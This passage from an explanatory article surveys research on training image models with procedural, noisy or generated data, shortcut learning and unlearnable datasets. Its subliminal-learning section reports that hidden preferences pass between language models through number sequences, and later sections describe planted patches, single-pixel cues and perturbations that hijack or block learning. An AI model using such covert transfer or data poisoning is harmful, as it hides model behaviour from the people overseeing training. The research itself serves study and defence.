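and marks the new position. The matrix $A_i$ turns and stretches, and $b_i$ shifts. With three rules that each move the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle, for example, the dots form a triangle full of smaller triangular holes. Each random set of rules defines one class of fractals, and small changes to its numbers give different images of that class.

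### Training without real classes

Procedural images contain no cats or dogs to label, so researchers train on other tasks. In contrastive learning, a program makes two views of each image by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to give both views similar features. If $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the two views and $z_j$ those of other images, a common error measure is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}+\sum_j e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}},$$

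where $\tau$ is a constant. The error is small when $z$ is much closer to $z'$ than to the features of any other image. Kataoka and colleagues used ordinary classification instead, with the network naming the set of rules that produced each fractal.

Neither task involves a real class. To measure how useful the network has become, researchers then train on labelled photographs. They either freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features, or fine-tune the whole network. In both cases, the final classifier learns about real classes from the photographs, and the procedural images only help determine the features it starts with.

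### What frozen features can do

Baradad and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning on one kind of image at a time, mostly with 1.3 million images, and then trained a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a follow-up, *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (2022), Baradad, Chen and colleagues collected 21,000 short drawing programs from the web. Places is a large collection of photographs of scenes.

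| Images used to train the features | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with natural spectrum, colours and edge statistics | 35.3% |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.1% |
| Four procedural collections together | 40.1% |
| 21,000 drawing programs | 30.3% |
| 21,000 drawing programs, images blended | 44.8% |
| Places photographs | 55.6% |
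| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

Training on images from the drawing programs gave poor results at first, probably because the network could tell the images apart by background colour and other easy cues. Blending six images at a time made these cues less useful. Using more programs also helped, and accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Using more images from the same programs barely helped. Drawing new images on each of the 200 passes raised accuracy only from 44.8% to 45.2%.

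Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, trained the weights without photographs. They stored the features of labelled photographs in a database and gave each new photograph the most common label among its nearest neighbours there. A vision transformer trained on images from an improved blend of drawing programs reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.8% for an untrained one, 47.3% after training on Places and 68.9% after training on ImageNet. On 102 kinds of flowers, it reached 75.2%, compared with 59.5% for the Places network. Deleting a photograph from the database removes its influence completely, because the weights never depended on it.

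The remaining gap seems to arise because the procedural networks do not group together the parts of an object. The Places and ImageNet networks produced similar features for the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel, but the procedural networks did not. A procedural network therefore often matched a photograph to another that had similar-looking regions but showed a different object.

### Fine-tuning gives a more flattering picture

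Training on fractals appears much more effective when the whole network then trains on photographs. The newest version, *FDSML* (Otake, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), replaces classification with comparison. The network learns which of two fractals has a formula closer to that of a third. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each collection.

| Network | Pretraining images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
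|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2021) | None | 87.6% | 62.7% | 76.1% |
| | Fractals | 94.1% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| | Places photographs | 94.2% | 76.9% | 71.4% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 96.8% | 84.6% | |
| Small vision transformer (2026) | None | 76.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| | Fractals, comparison task | 98.0% | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 97.9% | 85.7% | |

The 98.0% on CIFAR-10 is marginally better than the result from ImageNet pretraining, but it is an exception. On flowers, the same fractal-pretrained network reached 74.2%, compared with 93.7% after ImageNet pretraining. Fractal pretraining, like pretraining on Places, even lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, which already has over a million photographs to learn from.

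Pretraining on fractals gives a network early layers that detect simple patterns and transfer well, but most of the later layers have to change during fine-tuning for the network to recognise objects. Kataoka and colleagues pretrained a network on 1,000 classes of fractals, and it reached 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. Freezing only the first layer after pretraining lowered accuracy by about one point, while freezing all the convolutional layers lowered it to 49.4%.

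The pretraining task matters as well as the images. When a clustering program sorted the fractals into classes by appearance, pretraining led to 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, worse than no pretraining. Using the formulas as classes raised accuracy to 94.1%. Otake and colleagues kept the original fractals and improved results by switching from classification to comparison, but switching to their more varied fractals without changing the task did not help.

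### Variety, colour and spectrum

Baradad and colleagues (2021) compared the properties of their image collections with the accuracy of models trained on them. Accuracy was higher for collections closer to ImageNet by FID (a correlation of −0.85 between FID and accuracy) and for those with high recall (a correlation of 0.83). Precision, the share of synthetic images that lie close to a real one, had a correlation of −0.67 with accuracy, but the collections with high precision, such as rendered scenes of simple objects, tended to have little variety. Among collections with similar recall, higher precision went with slightly better accuracy, so realism isn't harmful in itself. This resembles the results for text-to-image generators, where a lack of variety did more damage than faulty texture.

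Natural colours helped too. The steepness of the spectrum was only weakly related to accuracy, but it was already in the natural range for nearly all the collections. So a natural spectrum may still be necessary, though it is clearly not enough.

Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, propose a measure based on how probable each image is under a model of real photographs. Real photographs vary widely in probability, from simple scenes at the high end to densely textured ones at the low end. Each synthetic image gets a rank between 0 and 1 based on where its probability would fall among those of real photographs. For a perfectly matched collection, these ranks are spread evenly. The measure is the Wasserstein distance between the actual ranks and that even spread, so it runs from 0 to 0.5.

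Gaussian noise scores 0.5, the worst possible value, because essentially every noise image is less probable than any photograph. Fractals score 0.43, and images from a diffusion model with moderate guidance score 0.09. Linear classifiers on vision transformers trained on these three collections reached 20.3%, 23.9% and 29.2% accuracy on ImageNet, respectively. The rank correlation between the measure and accuracy was −0.87, though across only nine collections. FID and recall also correlated with accuracy, but the new measure predicted it best.

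The 20.3% for Gaussian noise is surprising, since these images have no edges, shapes or natural spectrum. Untrained networks scored 4.4% and 1.8% in the two earlier studies. Those studies used a different architecture or a different test, so the comparison is rough, but pretraining on noise probably improved the features. If so, the improvement came from the training task, since matching two altered views of an image can teach a network to ignore changes in colour and position whatever the image shows.

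### Pretraining on brackets

Training on data other than images can improve an image model. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision transformer to predict hidden closing brackets in nested sequences such as "([])<>". They then discarded the bracket-specific parts and trained the rest on ImageNet as usual. The model reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.5% when starting from random weights, although bracket sequences made up only about 1% of the training examples.

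The gain depends on the order of the brackets. On CIFAR-100, pretraining on correctly nested sequences raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.0%, while pretraining on the same brackets in shuffled order lowered it to 67.2%. The useful changes were mostly in the last third of the network. Transferring only those layers gave 71.7%, compared with 68.9% for the first third. With fractals, by contrast, the early layers transferred best. Shinnick and colleagues suggest that the network learns general ways of relating distant parts of its input, which also help with images.

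These improvements are modest, and the networks still learn nearly everything from photographs. *Procedural Core* (2026) reports an even smaller improvement from a compact procedural initialisation. After 300 passes of contrastive-style training on ImageNet photographs, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 72.3% with the initialisation and 72.0% without it, and the advantage had shrunk during training.

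### Real shapes in random colours

Domain randomisation also uses unrealistic images, but it keeps whatever the task depends on. *SynthSeg* (2021) applies it to brain scan segmentation, which assigns every point of a scan to a structure such as white matter or the hippocampus. Ordinary segmentation networks often fail on scans whose contrast or resolution differs from their training scans, because a tissue that is bright on one kind of scan can be dark on another.

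SynthSeg trains on no real scans at all, only on label maps, which record the structure at each point of a brain but not how it looked to the scanner. *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs* (2022), a follow-up, describes how to turn a label map into a training scan:

1. Rotate, stretch and smoothly deform the map, so that the anatomy varies.
2. Pick a random mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$ for each structure $n$, and draw the brightness of every point from a Gaussian with the values for its structure.
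3. Multiply the image by a slowly varying random field, which imitates uneven sensitivity of the scanner.
4. Blur the image and lower its resolution by random amounts.

The original label map, deformed in the same way, is the correct answer. Since the program picks new brightness values for every batch, the hippocampus may be nearly white in one training scan and nearly black in the next. The network can't find it by brightness alone, so it has to rely on shape, position and the boundaries between structures, which come from real anatomy.

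The developers tested SynthSeg on 5,000 scans of six types and ten resolutions, without retraining it. It was almost as accurate as networks trained on labelled real scans and tested on scans of the same type. When two types of scan were very different, SynthSeg also did considerably better than methods that adapt a network from one type to the other.

SynthSeg tries to make its training distribution so broad that every real type of scan falls inside it. This works only for what the program varies. The program can produce almost any contrast, but a structure or abnormality missing from the label maps never appears in training. Real tissue texture is also missing, because the program gives each point its own random brightness before blurring the image, but the results suggest that segmentation hardly requires that texture.

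### One picture and a trained teacher

A network can learn real classes from images that don't show them if it is trained to reproduce the outputs of another, already trained network. This method is called distillation, and the two networks are called the "student" and the "teacher". In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained a student only on crops of a single large picture of a city, which they rotated, recoloured and blended with one another. For each crop, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's class probabilities and the teacher's.

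The teacher, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, classified 69.5% of test photographs correctly. The student, a larger network starting from random weights, reached 69.0%. It learned to recognise pandas, for example, though the city picture contains none.

The teacher assigns each crop 1,000 probabilities. A piece of a façade might get 4% for "palace", 2% for "prison" and almost nothing for "goldfish". From many crops, the student learns how the teacher responds to edges, textures and shapes, and it can combine the same responses to classify an image of a panda. When the student received only the teacher's top choice for each crop, its accuracy dropped but still reached 43.8%, even though nearly all of those labels were wrong as descriptions of the crops.

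The source picture matters as well:

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, after 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Space telescope image | 88.2% | 39.7% | |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| City | 93.1% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% | |

On ImageNet, the student trained on noise did no better than guessing, even though it had the same teacher. So the teacher provides the knowledge of the classes, but the images must contain enough visual structure for the student to learn it. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, a student could learn a good deal about them from noise.

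Asano and Saeed say that crops of the city picture worked better than crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but the two runs they compare had different teachers. With the same ResNet-50 teacher, the photographs worked better after 50 passes (50.9% against 45.6%). The single picture still works remarkably well, but there is no sign that it works better than a varied collection.

### Learning digits from noise

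In Asano and Saeed's experiment, the student copied the teacher's class probabilities. Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on what they call subliminal learning, in which the student does not copy even those probabilities. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 random starts. Their network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains on images of pure noise, copying only the teacher's three extra outputs.

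The student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Unlike the noised digits earlier, these training images contained no trace of a digit.

The student's digit outputs can improve because they share hidden layers with the extra outputs. Training the student to copy the teacher's extra outputs changes those hidden layers but leaves the last-layer weights for the digit outputs at their random starting values. The teacher's weights for its digit outputs started at the same values, and training adapted its hidden layers to them. If the student's hidden layers change in a similar direction, its digit outputs also begin to identify digits correctly.

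A short calculation explains why they should move that way. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher takes one small step $\varepsilon\Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T=-\nabla L_{\text{digits}}(\theta_0)$ is the direction that reduces its error on digits fastest. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the extra outputs on the noise images respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about $\varepsilon J\Delta_T$. A student that reduces its squared difference from the new outputs moves in the direction $\Delta_S=\varepsilon J^{T}J\Delta_T$, and therefore

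$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0 .$$

Whatever images the student trains on, its step never points away from the teacher's, so to first order the step either lowers the student's error on digits or leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two $J$s, and the product can be negative as easily as positive.

This covers only one small step, while real training takes about 300. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the angle between the direction that copies the extra outputs and the direction that improves digit recognition. The cosine of this angle was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. In a network with about 270,000 weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.002, positive or negative. Because the two directions were usually slightly aligned, the small effects apparently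 add up over training.

Removing the part of each training step that improved digit recognition lowered the student's accuracy on digits to 10.1%, although it still copied the extra outputs just as well. Computing that part requires labelled digits, so this is more a test of the explanation than a practical safeguard. A milder method, which holds the student's extra outputs near their starting values early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

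*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reproduced the effect, and gives the accuracy in the original experiment as over 50%. When the student could change only its biases (the constants added at each unit), its accuracy stayed close to chance. The digit knowledge in these experiments therefore comes from the teacher's weights. The noise images only let the student compare its outputs with the teacher's, and the comparison is informative because both models started from the same weights.

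Most of the debate about subliminal learning concerns language models, where a preference can pass from teacher to student through number sequences. The explanations proposed for language models do not easily extend to the digit case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* leaves that case open. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, but training updates all of the digit students' weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one language model and 1.3 in another.

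A preference passed on through numbers can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student language models on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal, then used each student to process a diffusion model's prompts. The diffusion model generated the favourite animal more often than it did with the original language model, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over.

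## Shortcuts that noise and generators remove or introduce

A network can learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. It then does well on new photographs of cows in pastures but may miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. A shortcut works on new images from the same source as the training images but fails when conditions change in a way that should not matter.

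They illustrate this with artificial pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The experimenters wanted the network to use shape, but at least two other rules also fit these pictures: location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A fully connected network learned location, so it did no better than guessing once the stars and moons could appear elsewhere.

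A simple rule is a shortcut only if it fails under a change that matters to the user. Comparing an image with the average of each class is one of the simplest ways to classify it, and it works when a network trains on noisy digits and then classifies clean ones. This rule is not a shortcut for centred digits from the same source, but it becomes one if the digits can move about the frame, because a shifted digit may overlap more with another class's average than with its own. The rule would also classify the stars and moons by location, since the average star picture is bright in the top right and bottom left.

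### A patch in the corner

The centroid rule also picks up any cue that has a fixed position and differs between classes. Suppose someone adds a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the top left corner of every seven in MNIST before adding the noise, and leaves the ones alone. By the centroid formula, the preference for "seven" over "one" is proportional to

$$\sum_k x_{*k}\,\big(\bar{x}^{\,7}_k-\bar{x}^{\,1}_k\big),$$

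where $x_*$ is a clean test image. The corner is black in ordinary digits, so the two class averages differ by 1 in each of the 16 patch pixels. A test image with the patch therefore gets 16 points towards "seven". Suppose that the strokes of a typical seven contribute 10 points and those of a typical one contribute −10. A one with the patch then scores 6, and the network calls it a seven.

Noise does not remove this cue. At $p=0.97$, the patch and the digit both keep 3% of their contrast, so the patch still counts for 1.6 times as much as the strokes. If the patch were added after the noise, it would keep its full contrast and count for more than 50 times as much as the strokes. The derivation of the centroid rule would then no longer strictly apply, because it assumes that every signal is weak.

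Noise suppresses cues whose position varies from image to image. If the patch could appear anywhere in the frame, its brightness would be spread over all 784 pixels of the class average, and its own contribution would fall from 16 points to about 0.3. Heavy noise therefore favours cues that stay in one place, such as those a watermark, a scanner label or a camera defect would leave.

These numbers are an illustration from the formula. The experiments by Tahmassebpur and colleagues include neither added patches nor shifted digits.

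The nearest experiment changed a single pixel and added no noise. For each CIFAR-10 class, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, set the same pixel to the same colour in every training photograph. They chose the position and colour that gave the largest and most consistent change from the original photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered photographs classified 15.6% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training. A small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 18.2%. When the researchers put the pixel for one class on a photograph of another, the ResNet-18 predicted the pixel's class 72% of the time.

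This is worse than the centroid formula would predict. In the digit example, a seven without the patch still scores 10 points and gets the right label, because the patch adds evidence without weakening the evidence from the strokes. In ordinary training, a network that can predict the labels from one pixel makes few errors, so it gets little training signal to learn about the objects. Wu and colleagues found that by the time their network reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less from their starting values than they did in training without the shortcut. If the centroid formula holds for patched digits, a network trained under heavy noise would use both the shortcut and the digit, whereas one trained without noise would rely mostly on the shortcut.

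### Noise linked to the label

Noise can be a shortcut if it differs between classes. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people publish photographs that are useless for training networks. They changed each colour value by at most 8/255, too little for people to notice.

Random noise of this size had little effect when each photograph had its own, but when all photographs of a class shared the same noise, accuracy on clean photographs fell after about 15 passes through the data. Averaging explains much of the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, so averaging over a class shrinks independent noise about seventyfold but leaves shared noise unchanged. The input noise in the digit experiments was independent of the label, and the explanation of why networks tolerate it depends on that independence.

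Stopping training early gets around shared random noise, so Huang and colleagues designed a stronger kind. They adjusted the perturbation $\delta_i$ of each image together with the weights $\theta$ of a network, and both adjustments lowered the training error:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

When perturbations make the labels easy to predict, a new network learns little from the photographs themselves. Training on perturbed photographs reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs from about 95% to 20%, even though each training photograph had a different perturbation.

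In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what such perturbations have in common. They gave each perturbation the label of its photograph and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the labels, depending on the method that produced the perturbations, compared with 49.9% for a linear classifier fitted to clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The perturbations are therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart.

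To test whether this property is enough to block learning, they made perturbations without using any photographs or networks. They drew random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, turned each coordinate into a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the values down until people could not see the pattern. Generating the perturbations took seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed photographs reached only 13.5% accuracy. Without the squares, accuracy stayed high when training included the usual random cropping and flipping. A perturbation therefore also has to remain effective after the image is altered during training, as the corner patch has to remain effective after averaging.

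The shortcut has much less effect if some photographs lack it. When Yu and colleagues perturbed 80% of the photographs, accuracy was 86.3%, almost the same as the 86.5% from training on only the clean 20%. The network still learned about the objects from the clean photographs, but the perturbed ones added almost nothing.

### What linear separability leaves out

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that "autoregressive" perturbations are not linearly separable. Each value in these perturbations follows from its neighbours by a rule that depends on the class. A linear classifier fitted 39.6% of their labels, compared with 53.9% for clean photographs in the same test. A convolutional network, however, can detect the relation between neighbouring pixels anywhere in the image. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable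 Examples Work*, trained a ResNet-18 on photographs with such perturbations, and it reached only 17.4% accuracy. Linear separability can therefore help a perturbation work, but it is not necessary.

Zhu and colleagues add that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images still reach over 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks can fall to 10%, the level of guessing. If a linear shortcut were the only problem, linear classifiers should suffer at least as much. They propose measuring the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for perturbed ones, which is high when one set of features largely determines the other. Independent random noise lowered it only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67, and left accuracy at 94.1%. Nine kinds of unlearnable data lowered it further, and accuracy tended to fall more where mutual information did. The measure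 shows how much the features changed, but not which cue changed them.

A network trained on an unlearnable dataset can also learn more than its accuracy suggests. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on perturbed photographs, kept their features, and trained only a new final layer on 5,000 clean photographs. With one kind of perturbation, accuracy reached 70.0%, compared with 36.0% for features from random weights. With shared random noise, features from early in training gave 66.8%. The original unlearnable examples were much better at preventing networks from learning useful features, which gave only 39.6% when each image had its own perturbation and 34.1% when each class shared one.

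So some of these networks had learned useful features of the objects but did not use them to choose a label. This makes the perturbations a poor way to protect privacy, because someone with a few thousand clean photographs can use those features. The perturbation can sometimes be removed, too. For linearly separable perturbations shared by a class, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images, then subtracted the part of each image that the classifier responded to. Networks could then learn from what remained.

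### Images that look mislabelled

Some patterns that people can't see predict the class of ordinary photographs too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed this with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, they call a numerical feature $f(x)$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

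$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's class, but small changes to the pixels can reverse it. For example, a faint pattern might raise certain pixels by 0.01 in cats and lower them by 0.01 in dogs. A classifier that sums over thousands of pixels may detect it reliably, but anyone who can change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse it.

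In the main experiment, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training photograph until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different, chosen class, and then gave it that class as its label. To a person, a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, a few broad classes |
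|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is the most surprising result. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a network that classified by visible objects would call new dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network must therefore have learned from the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs.

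Two published comments questioned how much this proves. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the version with random classes, so visible features account for some of that result. After training on the version with fixed classes, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed version to exclude this explanation.

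Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. He then repeated the experiment with fixed classes, moving each label on by one class:

| Perturbations | Fool a newly trained network | New network gives the true class | New network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
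| Built to fool one network | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network learned nothing useful about real photographs from the new perturbations, so it learned only the shifted labels. These perturbations exploit a defect in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such defects exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that the result supports their position, because perturbations that do not fool other networks also contained nothing that other networks could learn.

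They also noted that networks in their own experiments had followed the invisible features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for the standard method are less clear. When he limited the change to each pixel, the network followed the visible objects more often (40.4% against 23.7%). When he limited the total size of the change, it followed the invisible patterns slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%).

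Researchers now disagree mostly about how common each kind of perturbation is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as separate phenomena and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for perturbations that do not use features of the data.

Non-robust features count as shortcuts only under some changes of conditions. They predict the labels of new CIFAR-10 photographs, so for ordinary use they are as good as any other feature, but they fail when an adversary alters the images. The same perturbation can also be informative or misleading, depending on the label. Nakkiran notes that keeping the true labels on the images perturbed towards fixed classes turns the experiment into an unlearnable dataset. By symmetry, a network trained on it should classify new photographs of cats as birds, and make the corresponding mistake for other classes, 43.7% of the time.

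A network can also become fragile when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network relied on a simple rule and was robust. Memorising the wrong labels then made it fragile. Once it had fitted almost every label, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on almost any test image.

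### Telling where an image came from

Image collections differ in ways that networks detect easily. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of 12 collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The differences remained detectable in larger and more varied collections. In 2024 Liu and He repeated the test with a modern network and three huge collections, and it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

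Recognising an image's source becomes a shortcut only when the mix of classes differs between sources. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

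Such a network can seem to perform well. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia at one hospital and 10 at the other. A model that scores each X-ray only by its hospital gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it 57% of the time, and the same score 42% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.78. Within either hospital, or at a new one, its AUC is 0.5. Race could be a similar cue, since networks can predict it from X-rays.

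The same reasoning applies to mixtures of photographs and synthetic images, which detectors can tell apart almost perfectly. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the shares of synthetic images in two classes, and let $a$ be the average change that the generator's artefacts make to some feature. The artefacts then separate the class averages of that feature by

$$(s_A-s_B)\,a .$$

If generated images are added to a rare class until it is 90% synthetic, while a common class is only 10% synthetic, the difference is $0.8a$, and the network may learn that images with artefacts belong to the rare class. If both classes have the same synthetic share, the difference is zero. These figures assume that the artefacts are the same in both classes, which may not be true if the classes come from different generators or very different prompts.

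### Generated images against background bias

Generators can weaken a shortcut by supplying the combinations that a collection lacks. SynthSeg does this for brightness by giving each brain structure a random grey value. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to backgrounds, using Waterbirds, a standard test collection of 4,795 images. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can use the background instead of the bird.

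When prompted for the missing images of waterbirds on land, Stable Diffusion often drew water anyway, so it had the same association between waterbirds and water that the researchers wanted to remove. They therefore fine-tuned it separately on each of the four combinations of bird and background. They generated 5,000 images for each combination and used a filter to keep the best three quarters. They trained a ResNet-50 on these balanced images, then retrained only its last layer on the real collection.

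The table gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups. In the biased version, 99.9% of the real training images had the usual background. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a small set of images, and Group-DRO focuses training on the group with the highest error.

| Training | Original collection | Biased version |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, ordinary training | 63.7% | 29.0% |
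| Real images, Group-DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% |
| Generated from prompts alone, then last layer on real images | 74.6% | 69.9% |
| One DreamBooth generator per group, then last layer on real images | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Several DreamBooth generators per group, then last layer on real images | 88.1% | 84.2% |

Balanced generated images clearly reduced the reliance on backgrounds. On the original collection, Group-DRO did slightly better without any generated images, because it could give more weight to the few real images of waterbirds on land. The biased version had hardly any of these images. The researchers could still generate them by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on waterbirds on water and then prompting for land, because the model had learned about land backgrounds from its own enormous training set.

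All of this requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Someone has to notice that the background predicts the bird and label the images accordingly, which would be difficult for a cue that people can't see.

Generated images can also introduce new problems. On a face dataset in which age predicted gender, using one DreamBooth generator per group lowered accuracy on the worst group from 74.3% to 57.9%. The generated faces of girls covered only a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. Using several generators per group made the faces more varied and raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.0%.

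Some indirect evidence suggests that artefacts also cause problems. When Basu and colleagues mixed real and generated images in a single round of training, accuracy fell, which they attribute to differences between the two kinds of image. If all the images came from one generator, balancing the number of images per group would keep artefacts from predicting the label. But DreamBooth uses a different generator for each group. If each generator leaves its own trace, that trace predicts the class as reliably as the pixel that Wu and colleagues added. Retraining the last layer on real images should reduce the network's use of such a trace, but it doesn't change the features learned by earlier layers.
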